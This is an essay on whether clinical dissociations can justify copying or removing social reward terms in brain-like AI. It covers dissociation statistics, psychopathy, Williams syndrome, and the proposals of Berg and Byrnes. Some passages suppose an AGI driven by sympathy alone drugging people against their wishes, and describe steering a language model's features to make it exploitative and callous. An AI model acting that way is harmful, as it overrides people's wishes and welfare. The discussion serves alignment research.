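# Limits of inferring engineering components from clinical dissociations

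## Dissociations, clinical conditions and reward functions

A clinical dissociation is a pattern in which a person, or a group of people with the same condition, does badly on one task and normally, or much better, on another. Neurologists and psychologists have long used such patterns to work out which mental abilities depend on separate machinery. Some AI researchers now reason that if human social motivation can lose or gain one component, it must be made of components, and an engineer could copy one into an artificial agent, leave it out, or strengthen or weaken it. They cite people with psychopathy, who show little concern for the suffering of others; people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who are unusually friendly; and people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain, who tend to find strangers more trustworthy than most people do.

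### Single and double dissociations

An old stereo might play speech clearly but make orchestral music sound terrible. This is a single dissociation, in which one task fails and another does not. Worn speakers can explain the pattern, because music demands more of them than speech does, so nobody would conclude that the stereo has one part for speech and another for music.

Two stereos of the same model show a double dissociation if one plays records but gets no radio, and the other gets the radio but won't play records. General wear no longer explains the difference. If records were harder for a failing stereo than radio, the one that still plays records would also get the radio. The natural explanation is that the model has a turntable and a tuner, and that a different one has broken in each stereo.

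The textbook dissociation in neuropsychology is between short-term and long-term memory. Surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes of a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could not form long-term memories of new events, but he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was fine. K.F., who had a severe head injury, showed the reverse. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a test of learning new word pairs.

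The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains why K.F. mattered so much. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M.'s case fits that theory, since his damage could have affected a later stage. K.F.'s case conflicts with it, because a broken short-term store should have blocked new long-term memories too. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague, the psychologist Tim Shallice, about K.F., he said the case was theoretically impossible. Together, the two patients shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

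Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, find the idea behind the method in the physician Bouillaud's work of 1825, and credit Hans-Lukas Teuber with its first clear operational definition, in 1955. Teuber was considering how damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight. He thought that showing these patients could still do so by touch would not prove much, since sight might just be more fragile than touch. He also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who had trouble with touch but not with sight.

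Teuber required damage in different places because he was asking where in the brain a function sits. Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged in the 1960s, dropped that requirement because its practitioners wanted to know what parts the mind has, regardless of their location. In his 1988 book, Shallice examined which patterns of scores rule out task difficulty as an explanation. He also complained that researchers had begun to treat the step from a dissociation to separate subsystems almost as a matter of logic. Teuber himself had written of "conclusive proof", which was too strong. Davies holds that a double dissociation supports separate parts only when they are the best available explanation of it. Critics have proposed several rival explanations.

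### Modules, phenotypes and the timing of damage

A module is a part of a system, such as the turntable, that does one job and can fail or be removed while the rest works as before. Davies also uses the comparison with stereos and modular furniture, and requires only that each component make a somewhat independent contribution to the whole. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria are much stricter, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) lists being innately specified and hard-wired among them. A part of the mind can be a module in the weaker sense without meeting either of these criteria, so evidence for a module is not yet evidence that anything is innate. For example, people learn to read at school, but an injury might still destroy that ability alone.

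A phenotype is the set of observable traits and behaviour of a person or clinical group, as opposed to the genes or injury behind them. These traits occur together, so describing Williams syndrome as a case of heightened sociability picks out only one trait of a phenotype that also includes narrowed arteries, sensitivity to sound and great difficulty with drawing.

H.M. and K.F. both had acquired disorders, in which damage affects a system that had developed normally. Neuropsychologists designed their method for such patients. They assume, as Davies sets out, that the patient had the same mental architecture as everybody else before the injury, and that the injury removed something without massively reorganising what was left. A developmental disorder is present from before or early in development, so learning takes an unusual course and the person never has an ordinary adult mind from which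 something could be lost.

### Psychopathy, Williams syndrome and amygdala damage

Psychopathy is a personality disorder. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, distinguish people with criminal psychopathy from other offenders by their relative absence of guilt, little concern for the suffering of others, and shallow bonds. The causes are partly genetic and partly environmental. Most twin studies attribute between 45% and 72% of the differences between children in callous and unemotional traits to genetic differences, but no gene directly causes psychopathy. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, has no separate category for psychopathy, and researchers usually identify cases with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which a rater scores 20 items from 0 to 2. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* (2023) gives the usual cut-offs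 as 25 points out of 40 for ratings from files alone and 30 for ratings that include an interview.

Williams syndrome results from the loss of one copy of 25 to 27 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7 and occurs in as many as 1 in 7,500 people (Kozel, Barak and colleagues, *Williams syndrome*, 2021). People with the syndrome tend to be overfriendly and socially uninhibited. According to *Williams Syndrome*, a clinical reference article in GeneReviews, 75% also have an intellectual disability and 80% have anxiety about non-social things. A laboratory test for the missing DNA settles the diagnosis, so an overfriendly person without the deletion does not have the syndrome.

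The amygdalae are two small structures deep in the temporal lobes that help people respond to emotional signals such as frightened faces. The best-known patients with damage to both have Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder that in some people fills both amygdalae with calcium. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* (2014) reports that patients with such damage rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do, and that one of them, S.M., cannot identify fear in photographs of faces. Yet *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026) describes S.M.'s profound concern for others and mentions that she gave away her only winter coat.

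Urbach–Wiethe disease does not always damage the amygdala. *Molecular and neurological characterizations of three Saudi families with lipoid proteinosis* (2011), which uses another name for the disease, reports the typical calcium deposits in only one of seven patients. Amygdala damage from the disease is also hard to classify as either "acquired" or "developmental". According to *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion* (2013), researchers think the calcium encroaches on the amygdala gradually over childhood and adolescence, damaging it while the child is still learning about other people.

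Clinicians identify Williams syndrome by its genetic cause and amygdala damage by a scan, but they identify psychopathy by personality and conduct, which makes it harder to use as evidence. Lack of empathy is an item on the checklist. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) lists it as one of four "affective" items, along with lack of remorse, shallow affect and failure to accept responsibility. A finding that high scorers lack empathy therefore partly restates the criteria researchers used to select them. A person could also, in principle, pass the cut-off of 30 while scoring zero on all four affective items, because the other sixteen items are worth up to 32 points.

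### Reward functions and learned values

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an artificial agent in which the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour so as to get more of it. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. Designers often write it as a weighted sum of separate components, or reward terms:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

For a household robot, r₁ might measure how full its battery is, r₂ might penalize collisions, and r₃ might reward relieving someone's distress. The weights w set how much each term counts, so the designer can adjust a term by changing its weight or leave it out by setting the weight to zero. A social disposition could be an engineering component in this sense.

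Reward alone is a poor guide to action, because it often arrives late. The agent therefore learns values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow from a given situation. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V for a situation s each time the agent moves on to the next situation s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later reward count for less. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and the robot earns 10 points whenever it comforts a crying child. The first time, the value of being beside the child rises from 0 to 5, while the value of hearing the crying from the next room stays at 0. The second time, the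 robot hears the crying and goes to the child, where the value is now 5, so the value of hearing the crying rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. With enough repetition, the value of being beside the child settles at 10 and the value of hearing the crying at 9.

By then the robot has learned to hurry towards the sound of crying, although its designer wrote a reward for relief and included no term for crying.

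Neuroscientists have reason to think something similar happens in animals. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely track prediction errors of this kind, as an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* recounts.

### Brain-like AGI and the two parts of the brain

The *Asterisk* essay is mainly about Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that would learn by algorithms similar to the brain's and have a reward function written by its designers. Byrnes expects AI developers to end up with such a design because he doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. The essay acknowledges that if he is wrong, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

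Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts life with little useful to contribute and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes illustrates the steering subsystem with a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to undernourishment. They produce the feeling of hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also lower fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

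Byrnes expects to find comparable circuits for social drives, which are innate sources of reward or aversion that other people trigger. One candidate is the drive to feel liked or admired, which he thinks is innate partly because its strength varies so much between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it almost entirely. He also sketches a deliberately crude rule for envy, in which the circuit issues a negative reward when an unhappy person becomes aware that someone else is happy. A programmer could write that rule as a reward term in a few lines of code.

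Byrnes spends much of the piece on the problem that an innate circuit cannot contain the concept of an insult from a colleague, because people learn such concepts during their lives. He proposes a set of learned predictors, "Thought Assessors", that use activity in the learned world-model to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Someone who has learned to cringe when a punch is coming will cringe slightly at the sight of another person being punched, because the brain represents the two events in partly overlapping ways. The innate circuit can then react to that faint cringe without any concept of the other person. If this is right, a social reaction depends on both an innate rule and a learned predictor, and a person might lack the reaction because of a fault in either. Experiments on mice have found circuits in the hypothalamus that govern social seeking after isolation, which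 fits the general picture, but the details of the theory remain largely untested.

### The chain from test scores to a machine part

An argument from a clinical group to a component of an artificial agent has six stages: test scores, a dissociation, a separate process, an innate drive, a reward term, and a separable part of the agent. For example, Viding and McCrory describe children who combine disruptive behaviour with callous and unemotional traits. These children show weaker brain responses to other people's pain, but no matching difficulty in understanding other people's intentions. Getting from this pattern to a "concern for others' pain" component takes five steps, one between each stage and the next.

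1. From test scores to a dissociation. The gap between the two results has to be larger than chance and unreliable tests would produce. Bates and colleagues show that this depends on how closely the two measures normally go together. A gap that is ordinary between unrelated tests is remarkable between tests on which nearly everyone scores alike.
2. From the dissociation to a separate process. The claim that two processes exist has to explain the pattern better than its rivals do, including the dull possibility that one task was harder.
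3. From the separate process to an innate drive. The missing ingredient has to be an inborn source of reward or aversion, and other things could produce the same result. Viding and McCrory report that these children also look less at the eyes of the people who care for them, so some of them may react less to distress because they take in less of it.
4. From the innate drive to a reward term. A drive may do more than hand out reward, as the hunger neurons do. The designer also has to specify what the term measures, and "someone else's pain" is not something a sensor reads off directly.
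5. From the reward term to a separable part of the agent. Deleting a line of code is easy. Whether the trained agent then lacks one disposition and is otherwise unchanged is a question about that agent, and only experiments on it can settle the matter.

Each step needs its own support. If every step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance. Better tests and more patients would mainly strengthen the support for the first two steps.

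## Proposals that draw AI reward components from clinical groups

Two researchers have drawn lessons for AI design from clinical groups in some detail. Cameron Berg uses experiments on psychopathy to derive two rules for building safe agents. Byrnes starts from a theory of the brain, cites clinical groups in support, and arrives at a short list of social rewards that a designer might copy or leave out. They disagree about what people with psychopathy lack, and so about what an engineer should build into an AI.

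### Berg's two rules

In December 2022, Berg posted *Computational signatures of psychopathy* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The 20 items of the psychopathy checklist tend to fall into two clusters, and he looked for one main cause of each. The first cluster, emotional detachment, includes superficial charm, shallow feelings and lack of guilt. The second, antisocial behaviour, includes aggression, impulsiveness, proneness to boredom and disregard for rules.

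For emotional detachment, he relied on an experiment by Drayton and colleagues (2018) with 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man looked at pictures of a room containing some dots and a human figure, the avatar, who could see all or only some of the dots. A prompt told him whether to answer for himself or for the avatar, and he then judged whether that person saw a given number of dots. Most people are slower to report the avatar's view when their own differs. They are also slower to report their own view when the avatar's differs, even though the avatar is then irrelevant. Psychologists call this second effect altercentric interference, and many take it as a sign that people work out what others see without meaning to.

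Men with higher psychopathy scores showed the first effect as strongly as other men, but the second less strongly. Less interference means better performance, so a hard task or general slowness can't explain the result. Berg concluded that people with psychopathy can take another person's perspective when they choose to, but do it less automatically. He thought this might be the largest contributor to their emotional detachment, because it lets them choose not to think about their victims.

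His first rule, which follows from this, is that engineers should train models to predict what people value, feed those predictions into the agent's decisions, and make sure the agent can never skip this step. People do something similar when they keep quiet about a colleague's stupid remark because they predict that he would be hurt and don't want to hurt him. But a con artist also benefits from predicting how people will feel, so the agent needs a reason to care about how they feel. The dot-counting task does not measure whether participants care.

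For antisocial behaviour, Berg used a learning task that Blair and colleagues published in 2004. Participants saw eight numbers, one at a time and ten times each. Pressing the space bar won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points on four of the numbers and lost the same amounts on the other four. Participants had to learn which were which. Those with psychopathy learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the comparison group did. They pressed for the losing numbers more often, and unlike the comparison group, they did not make fewer of these mistakes when the losses were larger.

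Berg calls this finding well replicated and uses it to explain why some children stay violent. In his account, toddlers are often violent, but most learn that they lose friends by hitting. A child who learns little from such losses keeps hitting and may later break laws, because societies punish robbery but don't reward people for not robbing. His second rule is therefore that an agent must learn as robustly from punishment as from reward. He found this rule harder to apply to existing systems because most reinforcement learning combines reward and punishment into a single number.

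He also acknowledged that the participants might mind losses less, or might learn from them less efficiently. Only the first is a difference in reward, but under the temporal-difference rule the two can produce nearly the same values. Suppose someone presses a number ten times, loses 700 points each time, and expects nothing to follow. A slow learner, with a learning rate of 0.1, would value that number at about −456. A faster learner, with a rate of 0.5, who feels each loss at 65% of its size would reach almost the same value. After many more presses, the slow learner would approach −700 while the faster one stayed near −455, so a longer task could tell them apart.

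### What the dot task measures

Psychologists disagree about whether the dot task involves perspective-taking. When Cecilia Heyes replaced the avatar with an arrow, the interference remained, which suggests that anything pointing at some of the dots might draw people's attention to them. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, asked 49 people recruited online to mark on a number line how many squares they saw. An arrow interfered with their answers as much as a human figure did. Marshall and colleagues still concluded that the figure works through perspective-taking and the arrow through attention, but equal effects are weak evidence for two mechanisms.

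Other results are mixed. In an experiment by Furlanetto and colleagues, the avatar stopped interfering when it wore opaque goggles, as expected if people track what the avatar can see, but a later replication attempt failed. *Beyond avatars and arrows* (2021) reports interference from a completely unfamiliar figure with no features of a living thing. In *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, participants did not have to switch between their own view and the avatar's from trial to trial, and neither children nor adults showed automatic perspective-taking. If the usual effect depends on switching, it may have little to do with how people treat each other outside the laboratory.

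The high-scoring prisoners may then just be good at ignoring whatever is irrelevant to their current task. Berg himself mentions evidence that people with psychopathy pay little attention to information unrelated to their goals. But when these men had to report the avatar's view, their own, irrelevant view interfered as much as it did for everyone else, which counts against this explanation. Giving prisoners the arrow version would be a good test, because if high scorers ignored the arrow too, the effect would not be specifically social.

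Studies using other tasks mostly support the view that the ability itself is intact. *Thinking about Others' Minds* (2020), a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets the prison result as a weaker tendency to consider other minds in people who can do so when it suits them. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (2021) reviews several studies that found no substantial difficulty in judging others' emotions, though some found unusual brain activity during the task.

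Evidence of what people with psychopathy care about bears more directly on reward. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less than other boys about how their aggression would make a victim feel, especially when they imagined using it deliberately to get something. This looks more like a weak social reward than the dot task results do. However, they also cared less about their own feelings in those situations, so the weakness may not be specific to other people.

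Some critics reject psychopathy as a category. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) discusses the argument of Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, author of *Psychopathy Unmasked*, that there are no psychopaths. If he is right, a designer has no single condition to learn from, although the individual experimental results would still need explaining.

### Byrnes's reply to Berg

In a comment on Berg's post, Byrnes objected to the words "deficit" and "impaired" because they suggest that a part of the brain has broken. Someone who dislikes scary films, for example, does not have a broken part for enjoying them. They may have the same mechanism as everyone else, but at an unusual setting.

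Byrnes reinterpreted both experiments in this way. People with psychopathy might find losing points only slightly unpleasant, or might enjoy pressing the space bar to see what happens. He expected that in some other game their indifference to losses would help them win. To explain the dots result, he suggested that most people may practise thinking about others all their lives because it feels good, while people with psychopathy may get little pleasure from it and never form the habit. He said he was not very confident in this explanation.

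The two readings imply different agent designs. Berg's agent has a compulsory step in which it models other people, whereas Byrnes would look for the reward that makes an agent want to model them. A study that followed children over several years could help decide between the readings. If Byrnes is right, young children with callous traits should perform about as well as others on tasks that involve modelling people, and the gap should widen as the others practise.

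The image of a dial fits Blair's results less well. Even someone who minds losses very little should mind losing 2,000 points more than losing one, so mistakes should still become somewhat rarer as losses grow. A very low setting could make that trend too slight to notice, but the enjoyment of pressing may also partly explain the results.

Byrnes proposed a different pair of causes for psychopathy: weak social feelings, such as guilt, and a general under-stimulation that leads people to seek excitement. He thought each cause contributed somewhat to both clusters of traits, which might explain why the clusters occur together. He also predicted that a child disposed to psychopathy would develop it even in a community that taught only through rewards. On Berg's account, such an upbringing should help, because the child learns normally from reward.

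In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) later looked for psychopathic traits inside the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that researchers can turn up or down. When they turned up features for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, the model became more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, by more than ten standard deviations, but its ability to work out what people think and feel stayed intact.

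Berg and Lulla describe this as the dissociation found in people and as evidence of separable antisocial circuits. But language models learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of cold people who read others well. The model may have learned the pattern from those descriptions, in which case the pattern is not independent evidence about how minds must be built. The experiment also changed the activity of a trained model, not its training rewards, so it does not show what would happen if a designer removed a social reward before training.

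### The exchange between Byrnes and Cannell

Byrnes makes a more general argument from clinical groups in an online exchange with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI modelled on the brain. Cannell had claimed that any practical learning agent would acquire values fairly similar to human ones. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks guilt, pride, revenge and the sense of fairness all come from innate reactions that suited life in small groups of hunter-gatherers, and that an AI could invent a better solar cell without any of them.

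As evidence, he compares neurotypical people (those without conditions such as autism), sociopaths and autistic people. He says their social drives vary hugely, both in overall strength and in strength relative to one another. Yet each group includes clever people who achieve difficult things, so competence can't require those drives.

Cannell argues that a reinforcement learning agent would learn hardly anything if it relied on outside rewards, because the real world rarely provides them the way a video game gives points. The agent needs a general motive such as curiosity or empowerment, which is a drive to gain control over its surroundings. Cannell thinks that this motive and a few innate emotions, including anger and empathy, produce the rest through learning. In this view, people seek status because it gives them control, feel guilt because they care about others and regret harming them,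 and plan revenge because they are angry.

During their discussion, Cannell agreed that empathy is partly innate and that an agent could be competent without it. He explained that by "values" he meant long-term goals, which people mostly learn from their culture. Byrnes accepted that one innate reaction might underlie schadenfreude, revenge and pride. He still doubted that a very short list would be enough, partly because he thinks the brainstem has dedicated circuits for detecting eye contact and for disgust.

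Cannell and Byrnes agree that social motivation can vary while competence stays high, and the comparison of clinical groups supports this. The comparison doesn't show how many drives there are. If Cannell is right, a person with weak empathy should also show little guilt, affection or generosity, because they all develop from empathy. Byrnes would expect the same person to have several weak drives. To separate the two views, researchers would need to find people who care about others but feel no guilt after harming them, and rule out differences in what those people had learned.

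More specific comparisons of psychopathy and autism do not settle the question either. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Lockwood and colleagues with 110 young adults. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but took their perspective just as well. Those with more autistic traits showed the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation, although the participants were volunteers rather than patients and had rated their own traits. Cannell already treats sharing feelings as partly innate and working out what someone thinks as learned, so he can accept the result as easily as Byrnes can.

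### Four social rewards from shared circuitry

Byrnes has since proposed a particular mechanism. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he describes a hypothetical "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. When someone thinks about another person, the circuit picks up how that person seems to feel and issues a reward or a punishment. The result depends on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake, which the brain tracks through a brief jump in arousal. In simplified form:

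r = f × a × p

Here p is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), a is arousal, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If p is −3, a is 2, and f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, then a friend's distress produces a punishment of −6 and an enemy's distress produces a reward of 6.

*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts this circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether the other person is a friend and whom that person is thinking about.

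| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with them |

Byrnes thinks the two rewards in each row come from the same circuitry. People who make eye contact with someone are usually thinking about that person, so the circuit often fires when their pleasure or annoyance is about that person. It then rewards being liked without a separate rule. In notes from 2026, he is less sure about the two rows and suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies in similar ways.

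The four names may therefore refer to only two mechanisms. An engineer who copied the friend circuit could not weight Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward separately, because one calculation produces both. Yet Byrnes observes that compassion and the wish for admiration vary fairly independently from person to person, and he has to explain how one circuit allows this variation.

He answers that people differ in when the circuit fires. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to care more about being admired than about whether others are generally happy. He suggests that many autistic people instead react strongly to people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they end up with fairly typical compassion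 and a weak wish to be admired.

If Byrnes's explanation is right, Phoebe and the autistic people in this example would form a double dissociation between compassion and the wish for admiration, even though they all have the same reward circuit. An engineer who inferred two separate rewards from this pattern would be wrong. However, the explanation is speculative, and Byrnes says he has not checked its prediction that people with low arousal lean towards seeking status.

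Byrnes has removed envy from his own list. He used to regard it as a social instinct, but in a discussion under *Social drives 1* he explains it as frustrated craving. Watching Sally drink juice reminds a thirsty child of the juice he can't have, and an empty lunch bag could do the same with nobody else present. The child may come to see Sally as an enemy because she is the source of the unpleasant feeling. This accounts for the same behaviour without a reward term for envy.

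### Leaving out spite

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes considers which of the four rewards to give a brain-like AGI. He does not want to copy all human instincts, since they include bloodlust and teenage angst and have only operated in human bodies and cultures. He would keep Sympathy and Approval Reward and leave out the other two. The simplest method is to fix f in the formula above at a positive value, so that the agent never registers anyone as an enemy. He thinks the agent could still act against bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason to stop them.

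Byrnes expects that an AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would pursue pleasure for everyone regardless of their wishes, for example by strapping people to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward would push against this by making the agent proud of respecting people's preferences. He infers that some range of strengths for Sympathy Reward should work, since a very weak one would do nothing and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, but he does not know where that range lies. A designer would also have to set the weight for sympathy relative to the strength of Approval Reward.

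He also worries that leaving out an emotion could damage the agent's ability to read other people. In his theory, learned predictors train on a person's own feelings, so the predictor for anger learns when the person is angry. When the person looks at someone else, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, and the same predictor responds to how the other person seems to feel. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation.

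An agent that never felt spite would have no examples from which to train that predictor. It might then fail to recognize spite in a person, and its sympathy and its wish for approval would rely on less accurate information. Spite would therefore not be a module, because deleting it would also weaken those two dispositions.

Byrnes suggests several ways around the problem. Engineers could give the agent spite at a very low level or only during training, or they could leave it out and supply the missing information by some method the brain does not use. He has not worked out any of these in detail. An experiment could at least measure how much leaving out an emotion impairs an artificial agent's ability to recognise it in others, by training some agents with the emotion and some without it and comparing the two groups.

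Byrnes next plans to go through the research on human personality and try to explain differences between people by the strengths of their innate drives and reflexes. Psychopathy would then be an extreme combination of strengths in drives and reflexes that everybody has. The project would need a way to distinguish a weak drive from one of normal strength that rarely fires, and Byrnes says the two can produce similar personalities.

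Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle such questions. When a commenter under *Social drives 1* proposed several, including one on stage fright, he answered that he could explain either result. If frightened speakers looked at the audience more, eye contact might be causing the fear, and if they looked less, they might be avoiding eye contact. Even for his theory of laughter, which he considers unusually simple, he thinks good evidence would require tracing the connections between neurons in rodents.

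## From patients' test scores to separate mental processes

The clinical cases that Byrnes and Berg cite rest largely on psychological experiments, though Byrnes may be right that such experiments can't settle which social drives people have. Any argument from these cases starts with a comparison of two test scores.

### When two scores really differ

Neuropsychologists traditionally diagnosed a dissociation when a patient scored below a cut-off on task A and above it on task B. They usually convert each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of healthy people. With a cut-off of −1.65, about 5% of healthy people count as impaired.

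Suppose a patient scores −2.0 on A and −1.2 on B. The traditional rule classes him as impaired on A and normal on B because his scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. But he did badly on B too, since only about 12% of healthy people score lower, and his two scores are not very far apart.

Most healthy people also do somewhat better on one task than on another, so researchers have to compare the patient's gap of 0.8 with theirs. If r is the correlation between the two tasks, the standard deviation of the gaps among healthy people is

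√(2 − 2r)

If healthy people's standardized scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1. About a fifth of healthy people then have a gap at least as large as the patient's 0.8 in the same direction, so he may have no dissociation. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard deviation would be about 0.45, and only about 4% of healthy people would have such a gap.

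The traditional rule also produces many false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, nearly 4% of healthy people fall below the cut-off on A but not on B, and nearly 4% do the reverse. False alarms are a bigger problem among patients who are equally impaired on both tasks. If a patient's real ability is exactly at the cut-off on both, and the measurement errors are independent, one score will fall below the cut-off and the other above it half the time.

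In 2003, as Davies recounts, the psychologist John Crawford and colleagues proposed that the patient's two scores should also differ significantly from each other. Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite later used three criteria for what neuropsychologists call a classical dissociation:

- The patient scores significantly below healthy people on task A.
- The patient's score on task B is within normal limits.
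- The gap between the two scores is significantly larger than the gaps healthy people show.

The example patient's scores on A and B are too close to meet the gap criterion. At the usual 5% level, the gap has to be at least about 1.96 standard deviations, so with the same score on A, he would need a roughly average score on B.

Researchers often have only a few healthy volunteers for comparison, so Crawford and Garthwaite use the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a small group's average and spread. With ten volunteers, the chance that a healthy person would score −2.0 or lower is about 4%, compared with 2% if the researchers knew the true average and spread.

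A patient who is impaired on both tasks, but much more on one of them, has a "strong" dissociation. In *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite simulated two methods of finding strong dissociations, and both rarely misclassified healthy people. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a dissociation logically requires only a gap between the two scores, and that neither has to count as a deficit. Dropping the other requirements makes real dissociations easier to detect, and would also allow for traits that are unusually strong rather than weak, such as the friendliness of people with Williams syndrome.

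Even so, comparing a single patient with healthy volunteers puts a hard upper limit on statistical power, the subject of a seminar listed in World Wide's *Statistical Power*. Suppose an injury widens the gap between a patient's two scores by two standard deviations. He may have had a small gap in the opposite direction before the injury, which would hide part of the effect. Even with a million volunteers, researchers would get a significant result only about half the time, because adding volunteers does not reduce the variation among healthy people. Failing to find a dissociation in one patient is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

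### Task difficulty and crossed cases

A real gap between a patient's scores on two tasks may still only mean that one task is harder. In that case, damage reduces some resource that both tasks need, and the more demanding task fails first. Shallice calls this a resource artefact and gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

Damage to a single resource can even produce opposite gaps in two patients. Suppose one system performs both task A and task B. Performance on A holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on B declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might get 95% on A and 60% on B, and a patient with severe damage might get 5% on A and 15% on B. The two patients do better on different tasks, although they differ only in how much damage they have.

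In this example, the patient with mild damage does better on both tasks. A single resource can't explain a crossed pair, in which one patient does better on task A and the other does better on task B. If more of the resource never makes performance worse, the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks. The memory patients H.M. and K.F. are a crossed pair.

Davies adds that two classical dissociations may not be enough, since the patients' scores on one task might barely differ. For example, one patient might score 0.2 on A and −1.8 on B, and another −3.6 on A and −1.5 on B. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5, each patient could have a classical dissociation. But their scores on B are only 0.3 apart, which could easily be chance, so one resource could still explain both patients. For a convincing cross-over, the patients have to differ significantly on both tasks.

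The assumption that more of a resource never hurts is reasonable for memory, but less so for social dispositions. A trusting person may make friends easily but miss the signs of a swindle, while a wary person may spot the swindle but struggle to make friends. On tests of both abilities, these two people would form a crossed pair, even though they differ only in how trusting they are. Byrnes explains Phoebe in the same way, with a single setting that pushes compassion and the wish for admiration in opposite directions.

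### Striking cases and averaged groups

Crossed pairs, in which one patient does worse on task A and another does worse on task B, can also arise by chance when many patients are tested. Neurologists see many patients with head injuries and tend to write up the few with striking patterns. Suppose they test 1,000 patients, each equally impaired on both tasks. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, about 25 will seem significantly worse on A and about 25 on B. Someone who reads only about these 50 would think that the tasks doubly dissociate.

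Retesting the 50 patients would expose most of these false cases, because measurement errors rarely recur. But even a stable pattern can mean little. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) found this with a simulated network that had learned to form English plurals and past tenses. They damaged it 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Most of the damaged versions were moderately impaired, but some did far worse on regular verbs than on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse, although the network had no separate route for either. Juola and Plunkett conclude that researchers may learn little from a striking case unless they also know how typical it is.

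This matters less when a theory implies that a pattern can't occur at all. Caramazza and Coltheart (2006), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, compare patients to snowflakes. One theory of how snowflakes form implies that no snow crystal can have five sides, so a single five-sided crystal would refute the theory, however long someone had searched for it. K.F. was important for the same reason, but theories of social drives rarely rule out a pattern completely.

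Much of the evidence on psychopathy comes from groups rather than single patients. Group averages avoid the problem of hand-picked cases, but they can show a pattern that no patient has. If half of a group is severely impaired only on task A and the other half only on task B, the average will show a moderate impairment on both. This is one reason the psychologist Caramazza, in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986), argued for studying single patients. He thought averaging was justified only if every patient's damage was the same in all the ways that mattered.

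Caramazza and Coltheart doubt that such groups exist. If a mental system has m components and n pathways between them, and each can fail independently, there are

2^(m + n)

possible patterns of damage. With ten components and ten pathways, this is more than a million. They infer that two patients will almost never match. The calculation exaggerates, because it treats all patterns as equally likely, whereas strokes often block the same arteries and damage the same neighbouring areas.

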